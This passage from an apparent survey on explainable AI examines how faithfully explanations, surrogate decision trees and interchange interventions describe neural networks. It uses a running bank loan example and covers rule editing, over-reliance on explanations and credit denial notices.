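The network alone was right on 10 of the 14 cases, or 71.4%. Without warnings, people using the network did slightly worse than the network alone. With warnings, they did better than the network alone and better than they had done without its help. The improvement was significant for both the therapists and the less experienced participants.

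These warnings worked because Lee and Teo's program had learned the rules' thresholds from expert therapists' grades. The rules were therefore not an explanation of the network and could be right where it was wrong. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would never disagree with its model, so it could never give such a warning. The rules' disagreement with the network also identified its errors better than the network's own uncertainty did, with a score of 0.64 compared with at most 0.49, where 1 would be perfect. A bank could likewise use an officer's rules to flag cases for review without letting them override the network.

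In the second part of the study, participants made six rule edits across three cases in each of two conditions. Both versions of the program forecast how an edit would change performance before participants committed to it. One version also showed how the patients' positions would shift on a two-dimensional map of the network's internal representation, where cases that the network treats as similar appear close together.

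| Preview | Gain for the patient whose rules the user edited | Gain when applied across patients |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 11.50% | 2.38% |
| Forecast and map | 36.38% | −5.05% |

The map roughly tripled the gain for individual patients. The local gains are probably larger than clinicians would see in practice, because the network had got the cases wrong or the participant disagreed with it, which left more room for improvement. Lee and Teo also don't make clear whether the forecast and the final evaluation used different cases. If they used the same ones, participants could have adjusted their thresholds until the test score improved.

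When the researchers applied the edits across patients, those made with the map lowered performance, by 2.95% when therapists made them and by 6.46% when the others did. A threshold that suits one patient's way of moving can be wrong for another. Lee and Teo found a similar problem when they pooled the feedback and retrained the network. Its grades for range of motion improved by about 2% at best, but its grades for compensation got worse by about 15%.

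A loan officer could easily make the same mistake. Raising the debt limit to 30 might be right for one applicant with an unusually secure job, but it would also change the rule for every other applicant with debt between 20 and 30. RuleEdit gives each patient a separate rule, but a bank can't normally do that for applicants, so a preview for lenders would have to show how an edit affects other applicants as well as the one who prompted it.

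### Trusting an explanation too much

People have to doubt a wrong decision before they can correct it, and an explanation can make them less likely to doubt it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that required choosing the missing part of a pattern. The students answered first alone, then after seeing the system's answer, and again after seeing its explanation.

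| | Alone | After the answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The system's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

In a second experiment, 100 students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI system's answer was wrong on four of them. Students who saw a language model's written explanation with each answer rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who instead saw the probability of each option. Each group had only 20 students, and the differences between the types of support were not statistically significant (p = .055), so the experiment doesn't establish that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice.

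Explanations did help with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, which require reasoning about a written argument. Students who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% of those who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of its errors, 47.5% compared with 27.5%, but still missed more than half. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems, but the two experiments also used different AI models, so the type of problem may not fully explain the difference. A decision tree for loans may be more like an LSAT explanation than a puzzle explanation, since an officer can check every test against the application. In the postcode case, though, the officer would find every test correct and still be wrong about the network's reasons.

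People can also trust AI systems too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with AI help. When the teams were wrong and could have adopted a correct AI answer, they failed to do so 3.9% of the time. When they were right to begin with, AI advice misled them 1.7% of the time. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the teams missed 64.5% of the opportunities to correct it.

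Editing can create this kind of agreement artificially, because a model built from an officer's rules will usually agree with the officer, whether or not the rules are good. One student who used CoExplain said, "AI's prediction and my prediction are in line. I can trust AI's prediction." The student had helped write the model's rules, so the agreement was no evidence that either was right. To check an edited model, a bank would need evidence that doesn't depend on the editor, such as repayment records that nobody used in making the edit.

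### Wrong and overconfident edits

The students who used CoExplain's early prototype could see how accurate their rules were, but most still preferred their own logic to the more accurate guideline. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Another rejected the guideline because it didn't make sense to them. Several kept revising their rules without much improvement, and one gave up on a set of rules after four rounds and started again.

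This preference can be reasonable. A rule that fits past data may rely on a coincidence that a person can recognise, like the title "Mr" in Dix and Patrick's bank example. But the students were judging heart disease and house prices mostly from general knowledge, and what seems logical to a layperson may be wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that users who lack the relevant knowledge can reinforce incorrect reasoning in the model. They also cite a 2018 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. So letting people edit a model could increase their trust in it without improving it.

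Students accepted 89.7% of the changes that CoExplain suggested, and some relied on the AI too much. A pharmacy student accepted a new limit for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Another student let the program reorganise a whole tree, expecting it to produce a better one. A third noticed that the program kept removing age from a house-price tree and decided to go along with it. Students seem to have questioned suggestions more when they knew the subject.

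An 89.7% acceptance rate could be ideal or dangerous, depending on how many of the suggestions were good. To find out, researchers could include some harmful suggestions and count how many people accept them. They could also plant a fault in a model's tree and see how many people find and repair it without breaking anything else. None of these editing studies did either, and He and colleagues tested experts' edits in IDEA only on decisions that were already wrong.

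Designers can limit the damage from bad edits. Kulesza and colleagues gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button because users' feedback can make predictions worse. CoExplain uses data to correct users' rules, which can catch a badly chosen threshold. But this safeguard works only if the data are right where they conflict with the user's rules. Suppose an officer removes a postcode test because it discriminates against applicants from poorer districts. If the bank's past decisions were discriminatory too, a tree without postcodes will match them less well, and a program that optimizes accuracy may put the test back. The officer would need to bar postcodes from the model altogether, and the bank would need to judge the edit by something other than its agreement with past decisions.

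## How can one test whether an explanation gives the model's actual reasons?

A decision tree can match a bank's network on nearly every applicant and still test debt where the network uses the postcode. To check whether the network uses debt, the bank can change only the applicants' debt and run the network again. If the scores never change, the tree's debt test is unfaithful. Most faithfulness tests build on this idea, including J-Miner's word deletions and the experiments that damage a chain of thought. Other tests retrain the model, scramble its weights or swap parts of its internal state between two runs.

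### Removing features and keeping them

Let s(x) be the model's score for the decision that needs explaining, such as the probability of approval for an application x. Let R be the features that the explanation names. Write x^R for the application with only those features and x^∖R for the application without them. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures in 2020 that compare these scores:

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})\qquad\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

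An explanation does well on these measures if it has a low sufficiency score, which means the named features alone nearly reproduce the model's original score, and a high comprehensiveness score, which means the model's score falls a long way without those features.

The two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose an applicant has a good income, a guarantor and one missed payment, and the network approves the loan.

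| What the network receives | Score for approval |
|---|---|
| Income, guarantor and missed payment | 0.95 |
| Income only | 0.90 |
| Guarantor only | 0.50 |
| Guarantor and missed payment, no income | 0.45 |
| Income and missed payment, no guarantor | 0.30 |

Two possible explanations of the approval are "income" and "guarantor". "Income" does better on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 against 0.45 for "guarantor". "Guarantor" does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, scoring 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 against 0.50 for "income". The ranking reverses because of the missed payment, which greatly lowers the model's output for an applicant without a guarantor. Removing the guarantor therefore has a large effect. But the sufficiency test for "income" also removes the missed payment, which leaves nothing for a guarantor to offset.

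For feature attributions, which give each feature a number, Yeh and colleagues proposed *infidelity* in 2019. If φ holds the attributions and I describes a change to the input, infidelity is

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The product φ·I is the fall in the score predicted from the attributions, and the term in square brackets is the actual fall. The measure averages the squared difference between the two over many changes, so lower is better.

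Infidelity depends on which changes the tester chooses. Suppose that the model's score without the missed payment is 0.97, and that each change deletes one feature. Attributions of 0.50 for income, 0.65 for the guarantor and −0.02 for the missed payment then predict every fall in the score exactly, so infidelity is 0. But if a change deletes both the guarantor and the missed payment, the same attributions predict a fall of 0.63, while the actual fall is only 0.05.

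Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can disagree. They construct a model with four features and three explanations of one output, each of which ranks first on a different measure. No feature in their model ever lowers the score, so the measures can disagree even without a feature like the missed payment.

### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures of faithfulness in a common form and find that the designer of each one made three choices:

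- which altered inputs to compare with the original;
- which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
- how to combine the results into one number.

To measure comprehensiveness, the tester removes all the features named in the explanation together and records how far the model's score for its original prediction falls. For the *area over the perturbation curve*, the tester removes the features one after another, starting with the most important, and averages the falls. In both measures, a large fall counts in the explanation's favour.

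They argue that these measures disagree because an explanation such as "income" makes no definite claim. As a claim about the model's behaviour, it could mean that the applicant's income was enough for approval, or that the approval depended on it. In the loan example, the first claim is nearly true, but the approval depended more on the guarantor than on the income. A more precise measurement would not settle which claim to test, so the person choosing the test has to justify the choice from the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

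Given such disagreements, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) instead recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree. It cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, and the explanation method that ranked first on one measure often ranked last on another. This advice is sensible for a researcher who doesn't know how people will use a method. A loan officer who wants to edit a test has a narrower question, whether decisions depend on that test, and comprehensiveness comes closer to answering it than sufficiency does.

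The framework covers only tests of faithfulness that use the model's scores, so two networks with the same score for every input would always get the same result, even if they computed those scores differently. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could instead require the explanation to match the internal computation.

### The case of credit denial notices

They apply the framework to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons in a notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. It doesn't prescribe a single method for finding the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the law and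 the official interpretation remain in effect.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and colleagues, proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons in 2022:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Switch the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, and record how much each switch raises the predicted risk.
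4. Repeat this for every possible order of switching, and average each factor's effect.
5. Put the factors with the largest averages in the notice.

The choice of reference can change which feature looks like the problem. Suppose an applicant earns 42 and owes 25, and the network's estimate of risk falls steadily as income rises. Income might look like the main problem if the reference earns 90, but debt is the only problem if the reference earns 42 and owes 19. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the standard for approval, because the notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and should help the applicant see what fell short. One of the regulators' example methods also compares applicants with those at or just above the passing score. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile,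 at the 75th percentile on every feature.

Deciding what to do is harder when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise the log-odds by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in the application.

| Factor | Share under the procedure | Improvement if only this factor changes |
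|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

The procedure splits the joint effect of 4 equally, because each of the two factors comes second in half of the orders. A notice that lists two reasons would therefore name late payments and inquiries. But correcting the record of credit use alone would help the applicant more than correcting either of those. If that record were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

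Ranking the factors by the last column would not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, changing only one does not remove the penalty. Both factors would score 0, and the notice could omit the whole cause of the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues leave this choice open. Their framework shows a bank what it has to justify, but a regulator or court may still have to decide whether the justification is good enough.

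### Inputs that the model has never seen

All of these tests run the model on an altered input, and the alteration can itself affect the result. To remove income from a loan application, the bank could enter zero, the average income or another applicant's income, but a zero might itself be a reason for refusal. In the postcode case, testing the effect of debt requires applicants who owe little but live in the refused postcodes. The bank's records contain hardly any such applicants, so the network may respond to them arbitrarily, as it could to the applicants that TREPAN invented.

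Text has the same problem, because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examine Zhao and Shan's (2024) "soft" alternative to deleting the top-ranked words. The tester keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score, replaces the internal representations of the other words with zeros, and then measures how much the model's next-word predictions change.

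Huang and Chan point out that this favours explanation methods that give high scores to everything. Suppose two methods rank ten words in the same order, but one method's scores average 0.6 and the other's average 0.2. The test of sufficiency keeps six words on average for one method and two for the other, so the method with higher scores will probably look better although its ranking is no different. Their remedy is to raise each method's scores s₁ to s_m to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words:

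$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.49 keep 65% of the words on average, while their square roots, 0.9 and 0.7, keep 80%. With this correction, Huang and Chan compared methods on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method did well on soft comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on soft sufficiency. The two measures therefore disagree for reasons other than unequal deletion. The correction also leaves the altered text unnatural, since the models did not learn from text with random gaps.

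The filler matters for images too. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) study *insertion curves*, which show how quickly a model's output recovers as a tester restores an image's most important parts first, and *deletion curves*, which they define as showing how the output changes as the tester removes the least important parts first. If both curves use the same filler, the areas under them always add up to 1, so the second curve adds no information. Testers usually fill the gaps with a blurred image for insertion and with zeros for deletion, and any departure from a sum of 1 comes from that difference in filler.

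Møller and colleagues also train a separate network to produce explanations that maximise the area under the insertion curve. This is a reasonable way to find features that restore the model's output, but because the network was trained to maximise this area, a high score is weak evidence of anything else. They partly address this by reporting good results on other measures.

Another difficulty is that comprehensiveness on the probability scale can be tiny when the model is very sure of its answer, even if the removed feature supplied much of the evidence. Suppose the evidence for a decision gives log-odds of 6.9, a probability of 0.999. Removing a feature that contributes 2.3, a third of the total, lowers the probability only to 0.99. If the log-odds had started at 1.15, the same loss would lower the probability from 0.76 to 0.24.

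Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, reports that this kind of saturation distorts the standard deletion test for deepfake detectors, and instead uses a measure based on rankings of image regions. By that measure, the better a detector recognised fakes from a given generator, the more faithful its heat maps were (r = 0.94). If this holds for other models, explanations are least reliable where a model performs worst, which is where people most need to correct it.

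Researchers continue to use these measures despite the problems. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses sufficiency and comprehensiveness, computed on the top 10% to 50% of the words, to study how removing parts of a language model affects its explanations. Readers need to check how each paper defines the measures, because *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the usual formulas but swaps the two measures when it describes them in words. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Small differences between explanations on any one measure probably mean little.

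### Retraining, scrambling and planting

One way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train a new model on them. In *remove and retrain* (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the tester takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, removes them from all the training and test data, and trains a new model on what is left. The new model has learned from data with the same gaps as the test data, so if it is much less accurate than the original, the removed features carried information that the others could not replace.

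But the result describes the retrained model and the data, while the explanation was about the original model. In the postcode case, a correct explanation would name the postcode. If the bank removed postcodes and retrained, the new network could use debt instead, because the two are correlated in the records. Its accuracy would then hardly fall, and the correct explanation would look wrong. ROAR is therefore better for finding out which information a task requires than for checking why a particular network refused a loan.

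*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simpler check. The tester replaces a trained model's weights with random numbers and produces the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on anything the model learned. A related check compares explanations from a model trained on the right labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

Suppose a bank has a language model write reasons for its network's refusals. The bank can test these reasons by scrambling the network and generating them again. If the text still attributes refusals to high debt, it comes from general knowledge about lending. This check can only rule explanations out. A program that produced a different random explanation each time would pass it. A tree distilled from the postcode network would also pass, even though it is wrong about debt, because distilling the scrambled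 network would produce a different tree. The explanation method of Møller and colleagues passes a version of this check, which shows that its explanations depend on the model but not that they are right.

The most direct test uses a model whose reasons the tester already knows. CoExplain's method of converting a decision tree into a neural network can produce such a model. For example, a bank could convert a tree that tests postcodes, then check whether an explanation method recovers the tree from the network alone. A tester could also train a network on data with a planted rule, but this is less certain because the network may learn another feature that correlates with the rule. The tester therefore has to change the planted feature alone and check that the network's output changes.

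A tester can also use a setting in which the models should not have linked any class to particular words or positions in the text, as *Explanation Bias is a Product* did. If an explanation method still favours certain words or positions, the preference comes from the method. The paper also tried sufficiency and comprehensiveness in this setting, but predicted that they would struggle because they have little to detect when a model relies on nothing in particular.

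Planted cases are usually much simpler than the models people want to explain, so a method that succeeds on a network with two known tests may still fail when hundreds of features interact. A method that fails on the simple network is unlikely to be reliable on a large one.

### Exchanging internal states

If the bank can see inside its network, it can test the tree's intermediate steps as well as its decisions. The bank's tree checks whether income is at least 40 and whether debt is below 20, and approves the loan if both are true. If the network computes its decision in the same way, some part of its internal state should represent whether debt is below 20. An *interchange intervention* tests this by copying that part of the state from one run of the network into another.

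Take an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 25, and another with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, both from the same postcode. The bank proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the network on both applicants. Both get a refusal, one because of debt and the other because of income.
2. It copies the part of the state that supposedly represents "debt below 20" from the second applicant's run.
3. It puts that part into the first applicant's run, in place of the original, and lets the network finish.

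According to the tree, combining an adequate income with an acceptable debt should now lead to approval. This is a demanding prediction because both applicants were refused, so the bank could not have obtained an approval by copying either decision. If the network actually uses the postcode, it should still refuse the loan. If the bank has retrained the network to raise the debt limit to 30, it can check that edit in the same way, with a first applicant who owes 35 and a second who owes 25.

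Repeating the exchange with many pairs of applicants gives the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of exchanges after which the network's output matches the tree's prediction. The method is based on the theory of *causal abstraction*, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) present in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for finding understandable algorithms that are "faithful simplifications" of what happens inside a network.

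Researchers have applied the same idea to addition in language models. Adding the last digits carries a one in 27 + 64 = 91, but not in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model stores the carried digit somewhere, and a researcher replaces its value during the first sum with its value from the second, the model should answer 81 instead of 91.

In practice, a single neuron rarely holds a complete answer such as "debt below 20". The information usually spreads over many neurons, so researchers look for it with an *alignment map* φ, a reversible function that turns the internal state h into a new list of numbers. They exchange one or more of those numbers and convert the result back:

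$$z=\phi(h),\qquad z_i^{\text{first}}\leftarrow z_i^{\text{second}},\qquad h'=\phi^{-1}(z)$$

A common method called *distributed alignment search* adjusts the map until as many exchanges as possible have the predicted effect. An explanation can therefore pass partly because of how the map was adjusted.

### Can a flexible map fit any explanation?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. The proof needs five assumptions:

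- it is possible to list the inputs, as with texts or digital images;
- each layer's state still identifies the input exactly;
- each layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's.

Since the states identify both inputs, a flexible enough map can compute what the algorithm would do after the exchange and produce a state that makes the network do the same. In the bank's case, any tree with perfect fidelity could then pass, whatever its reasons, so the test would add no information beyond a fidelity score.

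Their experiments show that a computer can learn such maps. In one task, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The method therefore failed a check much like the one Adebayo and colleagues proposed. On a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

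One response is to allow only simple maps, such as linear ones. A linear map can rotate or stretch the state but can't look up answers, and the proof doesn't apply to it. In the experiments, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as it should if they were finding something the model had learned. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they sometimes don't. If a tester finds no match with a linear map, they can't tell whether the explanation is wrong or the map is too simple.

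Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of cases. The proof guarantees that a map exists, but not that a computer can learn one that works beyond its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. They conclude that generalisation should be central to these tests. But many of their other maps worked on ordinary held-out data, so the new cases have to differ from the training cases in some important way.

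### A linear map can also mislead

A follow-up paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), weakens the defence of simple maps. It shows that a linear map can join a part of the state that records a fact to an unrelated part that controls the output. The exchange then changes the output as predicted, even though the model never uses that fact to decide.

In the postcode case, suppose one layer of the network holds two numbers, g and n. The number g is 1 if debt is below 20 and −1 if not, but no later layer uses it. The number n depends on the postcode, and the network approves the loan if n is positive. Since debt and postcode are correlated, a typical applicant with an adequate income either has g = n = 1 and gets the loan, or has g = n = −1 and doesn't.

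If the bank copies g alone from an approved applicant to a refused one, n is still −1 and the network still refuses. The debt tree fails the test, as it should. But the bank could also describe the same state with a linear map:

$$u=g,\qquad v=n-2g$$

The refused applicant has u = −1 and v = 1. If the bank replaces u with the approved applicant's value of 1 and keeps v, converting back gives

$$n=v+2u=1+2=3$$

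and the network approves. The reverse exchange gives n = −1 − 2 = −3, and the network refuses. The debt tree has now made the right prediction both times, although the network ignores debt. Applicants with low debts in the refused postcodes would expose the error, but the bank could find the problem with them more easily by comparing the tree's decisions with the network's.

Sutter and colleagues prove that linear maps of this kind exist under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations, a more restricted class, can have the same problem under stricter conditions. They also found examples in real language models. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule and a competent model would not need one.

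Their other main example is the carried one in addition, which other researchers had proposed as a plausible step in the model's calculation. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Rotations had failed to locate the carried one, but exchanges made with the more flexible map changed the answer as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model still added almost as well without the supposed carried one, with an accuracy of 98.8%, compared with 99.1% when intact and an average of 99.12% without two random dimensions. They could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than ten, which is not how carrying works.

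This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because language models can sometimes make up for a missing part. The result also doesn't rule out that Llama represents the carried one in a way that a linear map can't find.

Researchers disagree about when such an exchange is misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion, in which an exchange works by combining a part of the state that has no effect on the output with a part that is normally inactive, and they considered the resulting explanations unfaithful. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using those directions doesn't make an explanation wrong. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the problem to joining two directions that have no causal connection in the model, but they admit that such independence is hard to define in a deep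 network. It is easy to recognise for gender and verb number, because the rules of grammar show whether the two are connected. It is much harder to recognise for debt and loan approval, because a connection is plausible and the test is meant to establish whether one exists.

Other methods for testing internal explanations also require judgment. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared three of them in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* and found that each accepts some explanations that another rejects.

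A tester can still make a false positive less likely. Sutter and colleagues move the model's state step by step along the two dimensions given by a map and plot the output at each point. When the rule is genuine, such as a plural subject taking a plural verb, sentences with plural subjects already lie in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the false gender rule, sentences about men and women form separate groups, but both lie in the region for singular verbs, and only the intervention moves them out of it.

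They also imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron that records gender but sends nothing to the rest of the network. A bank could use the same idea as a control. It could add a neuron to its own network that records whether debt is below 20, with no outgoing connections, and then search for the debt test with the same kind of map. If exchanges that rely on the disconnected neuron succeed as often as those in the original network, the original success is no evidence that the network uses debt.

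## Why can an explanation that agrees with a model still misdescribe it?

Exchanging internal states requires access to a network's weights and people who know how to use them, so many banks will judge a surrogate tree by its fidelity score instead. A correct score can still mislead an officer who wants to edit the tree, because it measures only how often the tree's decisions match the network's on one particular set of applicants, not whether the two reach those decisions for the same reasons.

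### Features that stand in for each other

Suppose the people in the bank's records who live in certain postcodes are exactly those in the lowest income band. The network refuses applicants from those postcodes and ignores income. A tree that tests the postcode and a tree that tests the income band will both agree with the network on every record. The two tests divide the applicants identically, so they have the same information gain, and the tree-growing program may use whichever column comes first in the file.

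Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, reduce the problem to two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂. The model B tests one and the explanation E tests the other:

$$B(x)=\mathbf{1}[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x)=\mathbf{1}[x_1\ge 0]$$

Fidelity is 100% as long as the two features are positive in the same cases. If they become independent, and each is positive half of the time, fidelity falls to 50%, even though neither the model nor the explanation has changed.

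If the tree tests only income while the network uses postcodes, an officer who finds the income limit too strict might lower it in the tree, but the network would still refuse the same people. The officer could also miss a necessary edit, because the tree gives no reason to look for discrimination by postcode. If instead the network uses income and the tree shows postcodes, the officer might have developers bar postcodes from the network, and every decision would stay the same.

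To find out which feature matters, the bank can change each one separately and run the network again. It should include approved applicants in this test. Refused applicants have both a low income and the wrong postcode, so if either is enough for refusal, changing only one will not change the decision. Yuan and colleagues point to another check, *internal fidelity*, which compares the surrogate's feature attributions with the model's. Here the tree's decisions would be attributed entirely to income and the network's to the postcode. But attributions depend on the method used to compute them, and both checks may require applicants unlike any in the records.

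Lakkaraju and colleagues also propose a way to build better surrogates. They train the surrogate to match the model even after the worst small change to a few features of each case. Suppose its average error under such changes is at most ε, and c is an allowed change to one feature. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,[E(x+c)-E(x)]-[B(x+c)-B(x)]\,\bigr|\le 2\varepsilon$$

The surrogate's average error is at most ε before the change and at most ε after it, so its estimate of the change's effect is off by at most 2ε on average. An ordinary fidelity score doesn't give this guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the kinds and sizes of change that the developers allowed for.

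Language models can also agree on answers while relying on different parts of the input. This matters when researchers study a model with public weights to explain a closed one. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes". They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured the change. For a typical pair of models, one model's answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's answers, but the changes caused by deletions in one model accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's changes.

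The models agreed on answers partly because both were often right. Agreement between Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o was 66% over all questions, but only 42% and 35% when Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by their correct answer. Where both models of a pair answered correctly, the effects of deletions could agree better than the answers did. The open models' attention weights were very similar, but attention in one model predicted almost none of the variation in how deletions affected another.

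Someone can also choose an explanation that matches a model's predictions perfectly but omits a factor the model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) found that misleading explanations can make legal experts more willing to trust an untrustworthy model.

### Errors concentrated in one group

CoExplain's trees for heart disease agreed with their networks on an average of 96.5% of cases. With 1,000 loan applicants, that fidelity would leave 35 disagreements. If all 35 were in a group of 100 applicants from one district, fidelity would be 65% in that district and 100% everywhere else:

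$$0.9\times 100\%+0.1\times 65\%=96.5\%$$

Tree-growing programs tend to neglect small groups because improvements in large groups count for more. TREPAN, for example, would grow a part of the tree with 90% of the applicants and 95% agreement before one with 10% of the applicants and 65% agreement.

A preview based on this tree would show the officer the wrong starting decision for 35 of the district's 100 applicants. If the bank built a new network from the tree, those 35 people could get different decisions before the officer had edited anything.

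*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured, on four data sets, how much less explanations agree with a model for some groups than on average. On data about who passes the US bar exam, a decision tree's agreement with a neural network was 11.5 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. For LIME, the gap was 21.4 points. On the other three data sets, the tree's gap was only about one point. The worst-served group was not always the smallest.

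Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that these errors can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. Suppose the network approves 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, while the tree approves 60% and 50%. An officer who saw only the tree would think the gap was 10 percentage points when it was really 20. A tree's simplicity may also reassure people. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that students in one study thought simplified decision trees were fairer than explanations of complex models, even when the underlying decisions were equally biased.

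Averages can also hide errors around a single case. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) picked 50 points close to a neural network's decision boundary and fitted a simple surrogate to random variations of each point. A score of 1 meant that the surrogate matched the network perfectly, and 0 meant that it did no better than always predicting the network's average output in the region being scored. The scores averaged 0.742 over the whole region but only 0.258 close to the point being explained. With Burger's settings, only about 4% of the variations would fall that close, so these errors hardly affected the overall score.

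Fidelity can be measured separately for each group and the lowest score reported, but the scores are unreliable when samples are small. Among 20 applicants, a single disagreement changes the score by five percentage points. For the same reason, Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combinations such as race and sex together. This check also misses groups that nobody thought to define. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends reporting the share of test cases where a local surrogate fits acceptably and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, which could help find such groups.

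Balagopalan and colleagues tried to reduce the gaps by training the tree on equal numbers of examples from every group, but this did not work reliably and substantially increased one of the gaps.

### Applicants unlike those in the sample

A surrogate learns to match the model on a sample of cases, and nothing in its training makes it match outside that sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested this with records from two states, two school districts and two counties. They used one place in each pair to build if-then rules that imitated a neural network, then measured the rules' fidelity in the other.

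| Prediction | Fidelity where they built the rules | Fidelity in the other place |
|---|---|---|
| New crimes while on bail | 75% | 59% |
| Graduating from high school on time | 66% | 51% |
| Diabetes | 79% | 61% |

The table probably overstates the effect of moving, because the first column uses the same records that produced the rules. Fidelity might have dropped somewhat even on new cases from the same place. Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, which used several rule sets for different parts of the data, did better. Its fidelity on the bail records was 82% in the first state and 77% in the second.

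Fidelity may fall less when the data changes gradually. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked explanations over four successive periods and found that fidelity declined only slightly for every type of model. The features in an old explanation were still the most important to a newer model, although a new explanation captured more of that model's decisions.

An explanation can agree perfectly with a model on familiar cases and still fail to predict what it will do with unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained hundreds of transformers, the kind of network used in most language models, on simple artificial tasks. Several rules gave perfect answers on data like the training data but different answers on other data. The researchers could use a network's attention patterns on familiar data to predict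 which rule it would follow. But when they disabled parts of the networks, they found that a pattern could suppress the rule it predicted. A pattern that predicts a model's behaviour therefore may not cause it, and a user who edits that pattern could get the opposite of the intended effect.

An edit can also change who applies. If the bank announces that it has raised its debt limit from 20 to 30, people with debts of 25 who would not have applied before may now do so. The old records contain few such applicants, so the tree's fidelity is most uncertain for the people the edit affects most.

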